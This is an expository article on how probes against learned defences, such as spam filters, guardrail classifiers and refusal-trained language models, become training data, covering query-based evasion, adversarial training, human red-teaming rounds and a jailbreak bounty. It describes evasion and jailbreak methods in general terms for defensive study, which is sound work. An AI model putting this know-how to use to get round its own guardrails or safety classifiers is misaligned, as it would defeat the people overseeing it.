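# Learning from boundary probes: how attacks on learned defences become training data

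## What boundary probes are and why both sides can learn from them

A learned defence is a trained model that decides whether to block, refuse or allow an input. Spam filters are the most familiar example. Others detect malware or payment fraud, and many operators of language models now use a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests is also a learned defence, although the same model both makes the decision and produces the answer.

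People who want to get past a learned defence rarely know how it works inside, so they test it with inputs. A boundary probe is an input sent to learn where the defence stops allowing and starts blocking, whether or not the input itself would do any harm. For example, a spammer might send a test message to his own mailbox. But every probe also reaches the operator's servers, and the operator can keep it, label it and train the next version of the defence on it.

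### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most learned defences compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. A linear spam filter gives every word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail, and adds up the weights of the words in a message to get its score. The filter blocks the message if *w · x* > T, where *w* holds the weights, *x* represents the words in the message, and T is the threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. For a linear filter, it is a flat surface in a space with one dimension per feature. For a neural network, it is curved and impossible to draw, but small changes to an input can still move the input across it.

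A defence's false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it allows. Moving the threshold on the defence's scores trades one rate against the other, and the resulting pair of rates is its operating point. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a spam filter trained on a mailing-list archive of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. When blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. When it was counted as a thousand times worse, the filter missed 165 and blocked 1. To reduce both errors, the operator has to change the scores themselves. That requires new labelled examples, preferably ones the current model gets wrong.

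### What an attacker can change and what an attacker can see

Evasion means changing a harmful input so that a finished defence allows it. Poisoning means supplying inputs that corrupt what a defence learns when its operator next trains it. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, thought that operators could prevent poisoning by curating their training data carefully and keeping it secure. That is plausible for an operator who trains on a closed archive, but one who trains on probes from live traffic lets strangers supply part of the training data, so attackers can use that traffic for both evasion and poisoning.

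Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with full access to a model (the "white-box" case) can work out directly which change to an input lowers its score fastest. One with access only to the model's answers (the "black-box" case) has to submit inputs and observe the results. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an attacker who poses as an ordinary user, learns only whether each probe is accepted or rejected, and can make a limited number of probes before being noticed or running out of resources. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, that even this attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who probes a malware detector knows what it is for, and needs some idea of which properties of a file it examines, because otherwise none of the changes would affect the result.

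### Ten queries

Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above a threshold, and an attacker who does not know the threshold can write a message with any score. They start at 0.5. The filter allows the message, so the threshold must be higher, and they try 0.75. The filter blocks that one, so they try 0.625. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so after ten answers the interval is 1/2¹⁰ wide, or just under 0.001.

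If the true threshold is 0.637, the ten queries are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875, 0.6563, 0.6406, 0.6328, 0.6367, 0.6387 and 0.6377, after which the attacker knows the threshold lies between 0.6367 and 0.6377. Working upwards from zero in steps of 0.001 would have taken more than six hundred queries. In general, bisection finds a threshold to within ε in about log₂(1/ε) queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) compare this with the roughly 1/ε examples a learner needs when it has to take them at random, in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*.

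The operator sees the same ten messages in a log. The early ones are far apart and show no obvious pattern. The last five all lie within 0.008 of one another, on both sides of the threshold, which is unlike ordinary mail. Stateful detection compares a query with earlier ones because the operator can recognise the attack only from the sequence of messages.

An operator can make an attacker's search more expensive by occasionally giving a wrong answer, but the search may still cost very little. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this defence on linear classifiers, using Amazon's prices for queries to a hosted model. Copying most of the classifiers cost 9 cents in queries without the defence and $3.65, about forty times as much, with random errors in the answers.

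The example generously assumes that the attacker can choose a score, when real attackers can only choose words. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how much harder this makes the attack, using two linear filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. Their simulated spammer sends messages to a test account behind the filter and observes which ones arrive. If features vary continuously, the method is close to the bisection above. The attacker takes a blocked message and an allowed one, changes the blocked message into the allowed one feature by feature until the decision flips, and then bisects on the feature that flipped it. Bisection doesn't work on words, because a word is either present or absent. So the spammer starts from a message that the filter allows and works back towards the advertisement he wants to send, keeping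 each change that the filter still lets through.

With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the median run took about 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. The resulting advertisement differed from the ideal one by 34 and 12 words respectively. These medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a word that changed the decision, which were 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other. Lowd and Meek chose their algorithms for ease of analysis rather than to minimise queries, and expected a spammer with some knowledge of the field to need far fewer. Even so, thousands of near-identical messages leave the defender much more evidence than ten would.

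The spammer in this experiment never learns the whole boundary and only needs to find one slightly changed message that gets past the filter. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a wider family of classifiers and confirmed that an attacker can evade them with close to the smallest possible change to the input, without reconstructing the boundary.

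### What each side learns

The attacker learns from probes where at least part of the boundary is. The operator already has the model and can compute the score of any message, but needs other evidence, such as probes, to see which part of the boundary attackers care about.

Labels add more valuable information by showing which of the filter's decisions were wrong. Suppose the messages that scored 0.6367 and 0.6377 are two versions of one advertisement for counterfeit pills, and a person marks both as spam. The filter allowed the first, which is a false negative, and correctly blocked the second by a narrow margin. Had both been a pharmacist's newsletter, the blocked message would have been the mistake. The operator cannot distinguish these cases from the filter's own decisions, because those decisions are what is in doubt. For the pill advertisements, the best repair is to retrain the filter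 so that messages like them score higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.63 would also block every legitimate message that scores between 0.63 and 0.637.

Active learning is a well-studied counterpart to this in machine learning. A model in training selects examples to be labelled, and an "oracle", usually a human annotator, labels them. A common strategy is uncertainty sampling, in which the model selects the examples it is least sure of. In a two-class problem, these are the ones nearest its boundary. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) illustrates the gain with 400 points drawn from two overlapping clouds. A model trained on 30 randomly chosen labels classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, compared with 90% for one that chose its 30 by uncertainty. The gap after 30 labels was smaller on real text, where uncertainty sampling reached 81% and random selection 73% at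 sorting baseball posts from hockey posts.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that stealing a model through its query interface is nearly the same procedure as active learning, with the attacker as the learner and the model as the oracle. Probing a defence therefore creates two learning problems with the same inputs. In the attacker's problem, the defence is the oracle, and its answers are correct by definition because the attacker only wants to know what it will do. In the operator's problem, the attacker supplies inputs that are already close to the boundary, but the labels have to come from someone who can tell whether a message is harmful. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), in *Adversarial Active Learning*, argued that security needs active learning more than other fields do because constant evasion attempts create an ongoing need for fresh labels.

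The analogy is somewhat too favourable to the operator, because an active learner chooses examples that will help it learn, and attackers don't choose their probes for that purpose. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review that shares its main title with Lowd and Meek's paper, describes an experiment in which inputs planted near the boundary, where an active learner looks for examples to label, made the classifier worse. Attackers also probe where evasion is easy, which leaves the rest of the boundary unexamined. Some probes have no sensible label. Settles describes a 1992 attempt to have people label images of handwritten characters that a learner had generated, many of which were hybrids with no recognisable character.

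### Spam and the arms race

Much of this was already visible in spam filtering twenty years ago. Early filters did well until spammers began to pad their messages with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues complained that the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the classifier by hand. They proposed treating classification as a game. The spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and gains when the message gets through. The filter's designer works out the spammer's best move and builds the filter to counter it.

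On the mailing-list archive, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when nobody had tampered with them, and all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter designed for tampering missed 93. This result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's exact weights. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic, so they studied what an attacker can learn by querying a filter.

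Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the filter's performance swung between two levels without settling. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then switched to other words, the old ones disappeared from the spam, and the filter after that treated them as signs of legitimate mail again. Each new filter was trained only on the latest round. A filter that had kept the earlier spam in its training set would presumably have been harder to fool this way.

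Biggio and Roli call this sort of contest reactive because the attacker devises an attack after studying the defence, and the designer then studies the attack to devise a countermeasure. Their example is image spam, which began in 2005 when spammers put their text inside pictures. Designers responded with signatures of known images and software that reads text in images. When spammers added visual noise to defeat the software, designers turned to classifiers trained on the appearance of the images. A designer who only reacts has no answer to an attack that nobody has yet seen. A proactive designer identifies likely threats, simulates them against the system and fixes what fails before release. Learning from probes falls somewhere between these approaches. The operator waits for a real attacker to act, but may catch the attacker still probing, before the main campaign begins.

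### The update loop

Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking how well their methods would work against a filter that its operator retrains frequently, and whether knowledge that defeats a classifier today would be of any use tomorrow. They had not tested either question. The update loop consists of frequent retraining on the attackers' own inputs.

1. The operator obtains probes, by generating them or by collecting those that other people send.
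2. In live traffic, the operator picks the probes out from among ordinary requests.
3. Someone labels each probe as harmful or benign, whatever the defence decided about it.
4. The operator retrains the defence on the labelled probes, usually together with older examples.
5. The operator tests the new version on the new probes, on earlier attacks and on benign inputs, and rejects it if either error rate has risen too far.
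6. The operator releases the new version. Attackers start to probe the new boundary, and the cycle begins again.

Guardrail designs from 2026 follow this outline but differ in how they update. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) trains a fresh model each round on all the data retained so far, so the operator can discard a bad round completely. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) starts a round when a monitor raises an alarm, and accepts an update only if the updated guardrail catches nearly as many attacks as before the traffic changed and blocks barely more benign inputs. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the base guardrail fixed and adds a memory of rules built from users' corrections, which may be wrong. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a newly observed attack can start an investigation but can never change the policy automatically.

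Probes come from three sources. Operators can compute them, using full access to their own model to find inputs it gets wrong. Training on these inputs with their correct labels is called adversarial training. Computed attacks are easy to produce in large numbers, but they are only as varied as the method that produces them. Operators can also have people or other models attack the defence. These testers find attacks that no formula would have produced, and their aims are known. Finally, operators can learn from real attackers, whose probes are the only direct evidence of what people actually try. Those probes arrive unlabelled and mixed in with everyone else's traffic, and the attackers may well know that the operator is learning from them.

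## Training against attacks the defender computes

An operator who attacks their own defence can compute from the model's weights which small change to an input would raise the model's error most, so they don't need the spammer's thousands of test messages. In adversarial training, the operator adds the changed input to the training set with its original label. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, so most of the evidence about its benefits and drawbacks comes from images.

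### The objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make its average loss small. The loss L measures how wrong an output is. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the largest loss an attacker could cause by changing that example slightly:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

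Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f_θ(x) is the model's output, and E is the average over examples. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and ε limits its size. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the operator's. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues took this form from robust optimisation, which they trace back to Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s.

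For images, ε usually limits the change to each pixel separately. At ε = 8/255, no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps, which people hardly notice. An altered picture of a horse therefore still shows a horse, and the operator can keep the old label without having it relabelled. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares this to active learning in which a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human annotator.

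### A linear filter worked by hand

For a linear filter, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Suppose a spam filter has two features, one typical of spam and one typical of ordinary mail, with weights w = (2, −1) and a threshold of zero. A spam message with features x = (1, 1) and label y = +1 scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, so the filter blocks it. The margin is the score multiplied by the label, and it is positive when the filter classifies the message correctly. Here the margin is 1, so the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.313.

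If the spammer can change each feature by up to 0.2, the score falls most when the feature with the positive weight is lowered by 0.2 and the one with the negative weight is raised by 0.2. Then δ = (−0.2, +0.2), and the score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. In general, if each feature can change by up to ε, the largest loss of margin is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

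| ε | Worst perturbed input | Margin | Logistic loss | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.313 | Blocks |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.4 | 0.513 | Blocks |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 1.4) | −0.2 | 0.798 | Allows |

The operator then updates the weights using the perturbed message. With ε = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step moves w from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.76). The worst-case margin rises from 0.4 to 0.82, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.366. The same kind of step on the original message would have moved w to about (2.13, −0.87) and raised the worst-case margin only to 0.67. ‖w‖₁ would have stayed at 3, so the spammer could still have reduced the margin by 0.6. The adversarial step lowers ‖w‖₁ to 2.92. The difference is small after one step, but over many steps it reduces the filter's reliance on features that an attacker can easily exploit.

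With two features, the spammer needs a fairly large ε to get past the filter. Real inputs have thousands of features, and Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the damage grows with the number of features. If n weights have average size m, the score can move by εmn even though no single feature moves by more than ε. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images, but 99% after the worst perturbation at ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

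### Projected gradient descent

A neural network has no such formula, so the operator has to search for a bad perturbation. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted range. One training step on one image goes as follows:

1. Pick a random δ within the limit ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of x + δ. This shows which way to move each pixel to make the loss larger.
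3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in that direction.
4. Cut back any pixel that now differs from the original by more than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually seven to ten times.
6. Treat x + δ as an ordinary training example with label y, and change θ slightly to reduce the loss on it.

Steps 2 to 4 apply the rule δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε). Steps 1 to 5 are the inner search, and step 6 is the outer update. The model will have changed by the next time the same image comes up in training, so the operator runs the search again from a new random start.

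The fast gradient sign method requires less computation because it takes a single step of size ε. On a linear model, this step finds the most damaging perturbation exactly, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. On a network, the gradient changes over the course of the step, so one long step can miss much more damaging perturbations nearby.

The outer update treats δ as fixed, although a different θ would have a different worst-case δ. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, this update still lowers the worst-case loss if δ is the true worst case. Neural networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply exactly, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

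Mądry and colleagues also had to show that PGD doesn't get stuck at a mild perturbation. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images. The searches ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

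### Early results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits from the standard MNIST data set, giving equal weight to clean images and images altered by the one-step method. The error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered images, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out in a high-dimensional input, so training has to use changes chosen to cause errors.

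The 17.9% came from a test with the same one-step attack used in training. Such a test can be misleading. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that the method produces but had no resistance to PGD.

Training on PGD itself worked much better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. PGD training failed on small networks, which assigned every image to the same class, although they classified images accurately after ordinary training.

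All these attacks assume full access to the model. Attackers without it can train their own model, compute perturbations on it, and try them on the target. The robust network's accuracy was 64.2% against perturbations computed on a separately trained copy, and about 86% when the copy had received only ordinary training. The operator's own attack is therefore stronger than those many outsiders could compute, as long as the outsiders make only small changes to the pixels.

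### What it costs

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images in networks other than the one that fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training at 8/255 lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised its accuracy under attack from zero to 41.9%. Training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images recovered five points of clean accuracy but lost four points under attack.

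Tsipras and colleagues argued that a classifier must lose some accuracy on clean inputs to resist attacks. In their constructed example, one feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. Many others are each only very slightly correlated with the label, but their average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on it. An attacker who can shift every weak feature slightly can reverse them all at once, but the strong feature is too large to flip. They proved that in this example, any classifier at least 99% accurate on clean inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of both clean and attacked inputs. The innocent words in a spam filter are much like the weak features. Each is mild evidence of ordinary mail and together they are useful, but a spammer can add them at will.

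*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. One is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The other is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of the decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to push across. The paper's training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss, and the operator chooses the weight on the boundary term. On CIFAR-10, raising that weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network, TRADES reached 84.9% on clean images and 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack.

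Setting the TRADES weight is like choosing an operating point, except that changing the weight means retraining the model, whereas moving a threshold takes a second. The boundary term compares the model's output on an input with its output on the perturbed version. It doesn't need the correct label, so an operator could apply it to unlabelled traffic.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that it is not, at least for image classification. In the standard test sets, images of different classes are almost never close enough for a permitted perturbation to turn one into another, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. On this view, current training methods cause the loss. This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions about images from a constructed example. The argument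 is weaker for spam filters, whose operators cannot assume that spam and ordinary mail are so well separated, because spammers work to make them look alike.

Ordinary networks can usually train indefinitely without getting worse on new data, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that prolonged adversarial training makes networks worse at classifying new images under attack. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They called this robust overfitting and found that it also affected TRADES.

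Rice and colleagues found that the best remedy was to stop training early. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, matched the published error rate of TRADES, and none of the other standard remedies did better on its own. They picked the stopping point using the test images, so the 43.2% is slightly optimistic. An operator needs a separate set of attacked inputs to choose the stopping point, because the problem doesn't show up in the training loss or the accuracy on clean inputs.

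A ten-step search makes each training step take about nine times as much computing time, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reduced that time by returning to one-step attacks, but started them from a random point. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. They also identified "catastrophic overfitting", a failure that may explain why earlier attempts at one-step training had not worked.

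### Image classifiers since 2024

Accuracy under attack has improved slowly, even on CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers label nearly all clean images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 with a model trained on 300 million synthetic images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests entries with a fixed set of four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% under attack. On ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is 4/255, the best model classified 78.8% of clean images correctly and 62.1% under attack. In July 2026, the newest models on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

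Bunzel was mainly interested in how much accuracy robust models lose on clean inputs. Papers on robustness seldom compare this accuracy with an ordinary model's. Where he could find an ordinary model of the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the data set and the kind of perturbation. Most guardrails receive far more benign traffic than harmful. If a loss of four points fell entirely on benign inputs, a service with a million benign requests a day would wrongly block 40,000 more of them. The comparison is rough, because the image benchmarks perturb every picture, whereas a spammer alters only spam. An operator can likewise restrict the inner search to harmful examples.

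More computing power is unlikely to close the gap to perfect accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to a range of training runs and predicted that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. People in their small study also scored about 90% on attacked images. In roughly one image in ten, the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Copying the original label therefore sometimes produces a wrong one, even when the perturbation stays within a limit that researchers chose to keep it imperceptible.

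### Why text is harder

A guardrail reads text, which doesn't allow small changes of this kind. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The gradient may point in a direction that would raise the loss, but there is usually no token a short step in that direction. The operator has to test whole substitutions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the length of the text.

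Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the size of a change to text. Adding "not" alters one token and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every token without changing the meaning. A small limit on the number of changed words therefore allows some texts whose label has changed and excludes most of the rewordings an attacker would try. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain, and nobody has found a simple text equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images.

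Researchers have avoided the need to search over words by changing a language model's embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers into which the model first converts each token, and it can be changed by any amount. The operator adds a perturbation δ to the embeddings of a harmful request, uses gradients to find the δ most likely to make the model comply, and trains the model to refuse anyway. This method is called embedding-space or "continuous" adversarial training.

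The perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any text a user could type, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against attacks written in words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for a simplified model, a linear transformer. It derives an upper limit on the model's error under attacks on the original input, and shows that this limit falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. Good results also require an embedding step that doesn't stretch or shrink its inputs too much. Real language models are much more complicated than a linear transformer, so the theory helps explain why the method works but doesn't predict how well it will work in a given product.

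*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds a second worst case to training, in how the attacked examples are weighted. Ordinary training weights them equally. The paper's method, WARDEN, searches for the weights that make the total loss largest, within a limit on how far they may depart from equal. In effect, the model trains more on the requests that still get past it.

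### Perturbing the model's internal activations

An operator can also perturb a language model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes a request. This method is called latent adversarial training. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it, that activations represent high-level concepts more abstractly than the input does, so training at this level may produce more lasting changes. A single shift in the activations might stand in for many different wordings of the same attack.

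*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a detailed recipe. Each training example consists of a request, a harmful answer and a harmless answer. The inner search runs 16 steps of PGD on the activations at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24. It looks for the perturbation δ, of length less than 6.0, that makes the harmless answer least likely and the harmful one most likely. The outer update then takes four gradient steps to make the model give the harmless answer despite the perturbation, changing only a small set of added weights. The whole run lasts 500 steps.

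As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers. They found that, in networks whose activations had no upper limit, training made the activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered. The same problem makes results for latent perturbations difficult to compare across models, because a perturbation of length 6.0 may be severe in one model and negligible in another.

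Recent work has concentrated on reducing the computation and data that latent training needs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a form of latent training that avoids updating all of the model's parameters. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) criticises latent training for needing more than 150,000 examples and sometimes making the model much less useful. Its alternative keeps the latent perturbations but replaces the harmful requests with statements about personality, and the inner search pushes the model towards agreeing with undesirable ones. The paper reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. If this holds up, an operator could train a defence without first collecting attacks. So far the claim comes from the method's developers, who also supply the criticism of earlier latent training.

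### What the training promises

If the loss is small for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack can succeed. Mądry and colleagues presented this as the main attraction of the min-max objective. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because PGD finds a bad perturbation but cannot rule out a worse one. Some methods can prove that no perturbation within the limit changes a model's answer, but Rice and colleagues noted that these methods do not always scale to large networks. Without such a proof, the operator has evidence of resistance only to the attacks that their own search can find.

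Resistance can end abruptly outside the set of changes permitted in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and it stayed above 89% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried within that limit. Accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. Measuring the size of a change differently can also expose weaknesses, so the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) attacks ten RobustBench models under three different measures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that an image classifier trained with PGD can resist small changes without having learned the category a person has in mind.

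Most of the danger to a guardrail lies outside any set that the operator would think to search. Someone whose request is blocked can reword it completely, translate it, or spread it over several messages. These changes all put the request far from the original under any measure based on changed words, and a limited shift in the activations would cover them only by coincidence. The operator can enlarge ε, but then the labels stop being correct for some perturbed inputs, and clean accuracy falls further.

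Operators therefore also look for probes from human testers, attacking models trained by reinforcement learning, and real attackers. These outside probes can show them a kind of change that their inner search left out. They can then add the probe to the training set and run the inner search around it, which extends the defence to many close variants of an attack that the search would never have reached from the original request. But an unfamiliar probe often has no nearby example whose label can be copied, so someone has to decide whether it is harmful.

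## Collecting probes from testers and automated attackers

Human testers and attacking models can supply probes before a real attacker has tried anything similar. But these probes can be expensive, and they resemble real attacks only to the extent that the testers' access, goals and rewards match a real attacker's.

### Rounds of attack and retraining

Much of the method comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues paid crowd workers to write statements that a language model would misjudge. Each round went as follows:

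1. A worker read a passage and wrote a statement to fit a given label, such as "contradiction".
2. The model judged the statement, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. When a statement fooled the model, two other people checked the label. A third settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded statements that remained in dispute.
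4. The researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples, including those that had failed to fool the old one, and began the next round against it.

The checkers did not confirm many of the apparent successes. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of the statements, but the checkers confirmed a mistake on only 18.3%. In the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%. Training on every input that seemed to fool the model would have taught it many doubtful labels.

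Retraining helped most against attacks from rounds already in the training data. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, the model workers attacked in the first round, on test sets of each round's confirmed mistakes. Random guessing would score 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
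| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

BERT started at zero on the first test because that test contained only statements it had got wrong. Training on the first round's data raised its score on that test by 44 points, but on the third test by only half a point. The third round also used a wider range of passages, including news and fiction, which may explain part of the difference. After all three rounds, accuracy on ordinary test data fell only slightly, from 91.3% to 90.9% on one standard benchmark and from 86.7% to 85.6% on another.

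Nie and colleagues kept some workers' statements out of the training data. Before any adversarial training, BERT scored about 20% on both these workers' statements and the whole test set. After three rounds, it scored 46.3% on their statements and 50.5% on the whole set. It had probably learned some habits of particular writers, and a defence trained on attacks from a small team of testers could easily have the same weakness.

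The attacks also became harder to find. Workers needed 3.4 tries on average in the first round and 6.4 in the second, and the mean time per confirmed mistake rose from 199 to 355 seconds.

Dynabench gathers data from human adversaries in the same way and includes a hate-speech data set that Vidgen and colleagues built in four rounds. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) uses this data set and Adversarial NLI to test whether a defender can prepare for later rounds by generating more attacks like the human ones from an early round.

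### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character was injured. They wanted this filter never to fail, and had people attack it repeatedly. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

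The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three ways, retraining after each. First, contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts that described an injury but received a low score from the classifier. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased these attacks, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier had allowed. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The tool used gradients, as computed attacks do, but a person decided whether the text still described an injury.

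That decision also mattered for the paraphrases, because the researchers could not have copied labels from the originals, as one can with slightly altered pictures. Human labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 46% of the examples that contractors had written unaided.

Retraining doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This improvement did not show up on ordinary test data. Of 100,033 fresh excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first and last classifiers each missed two. Attacks that beat the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

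The filter could be very strict because the story generator could write another continuation whenever one was blocked. It blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers saw almost no loss of quality. A guardrail that blocked a quarter of its users' harmless requests would be useless for most purposes.

The 26-minute figure also depends on who was attacking. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. The researchers searched differently and found more blatant failures with the same tool. They had also tried to train a language model as an attacker, but failed. Later teams succeeded with stronger models.

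### Bounties for jailbreaks

A bounty programme recruits more varied attackers by paying for results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used one to test guardrails against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give harmful information it would normally withhold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic gave testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer them all.

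Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. Their total effort was an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and they were paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour on the central estimate. That rate is low for skilled work because most of the money depended on success. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

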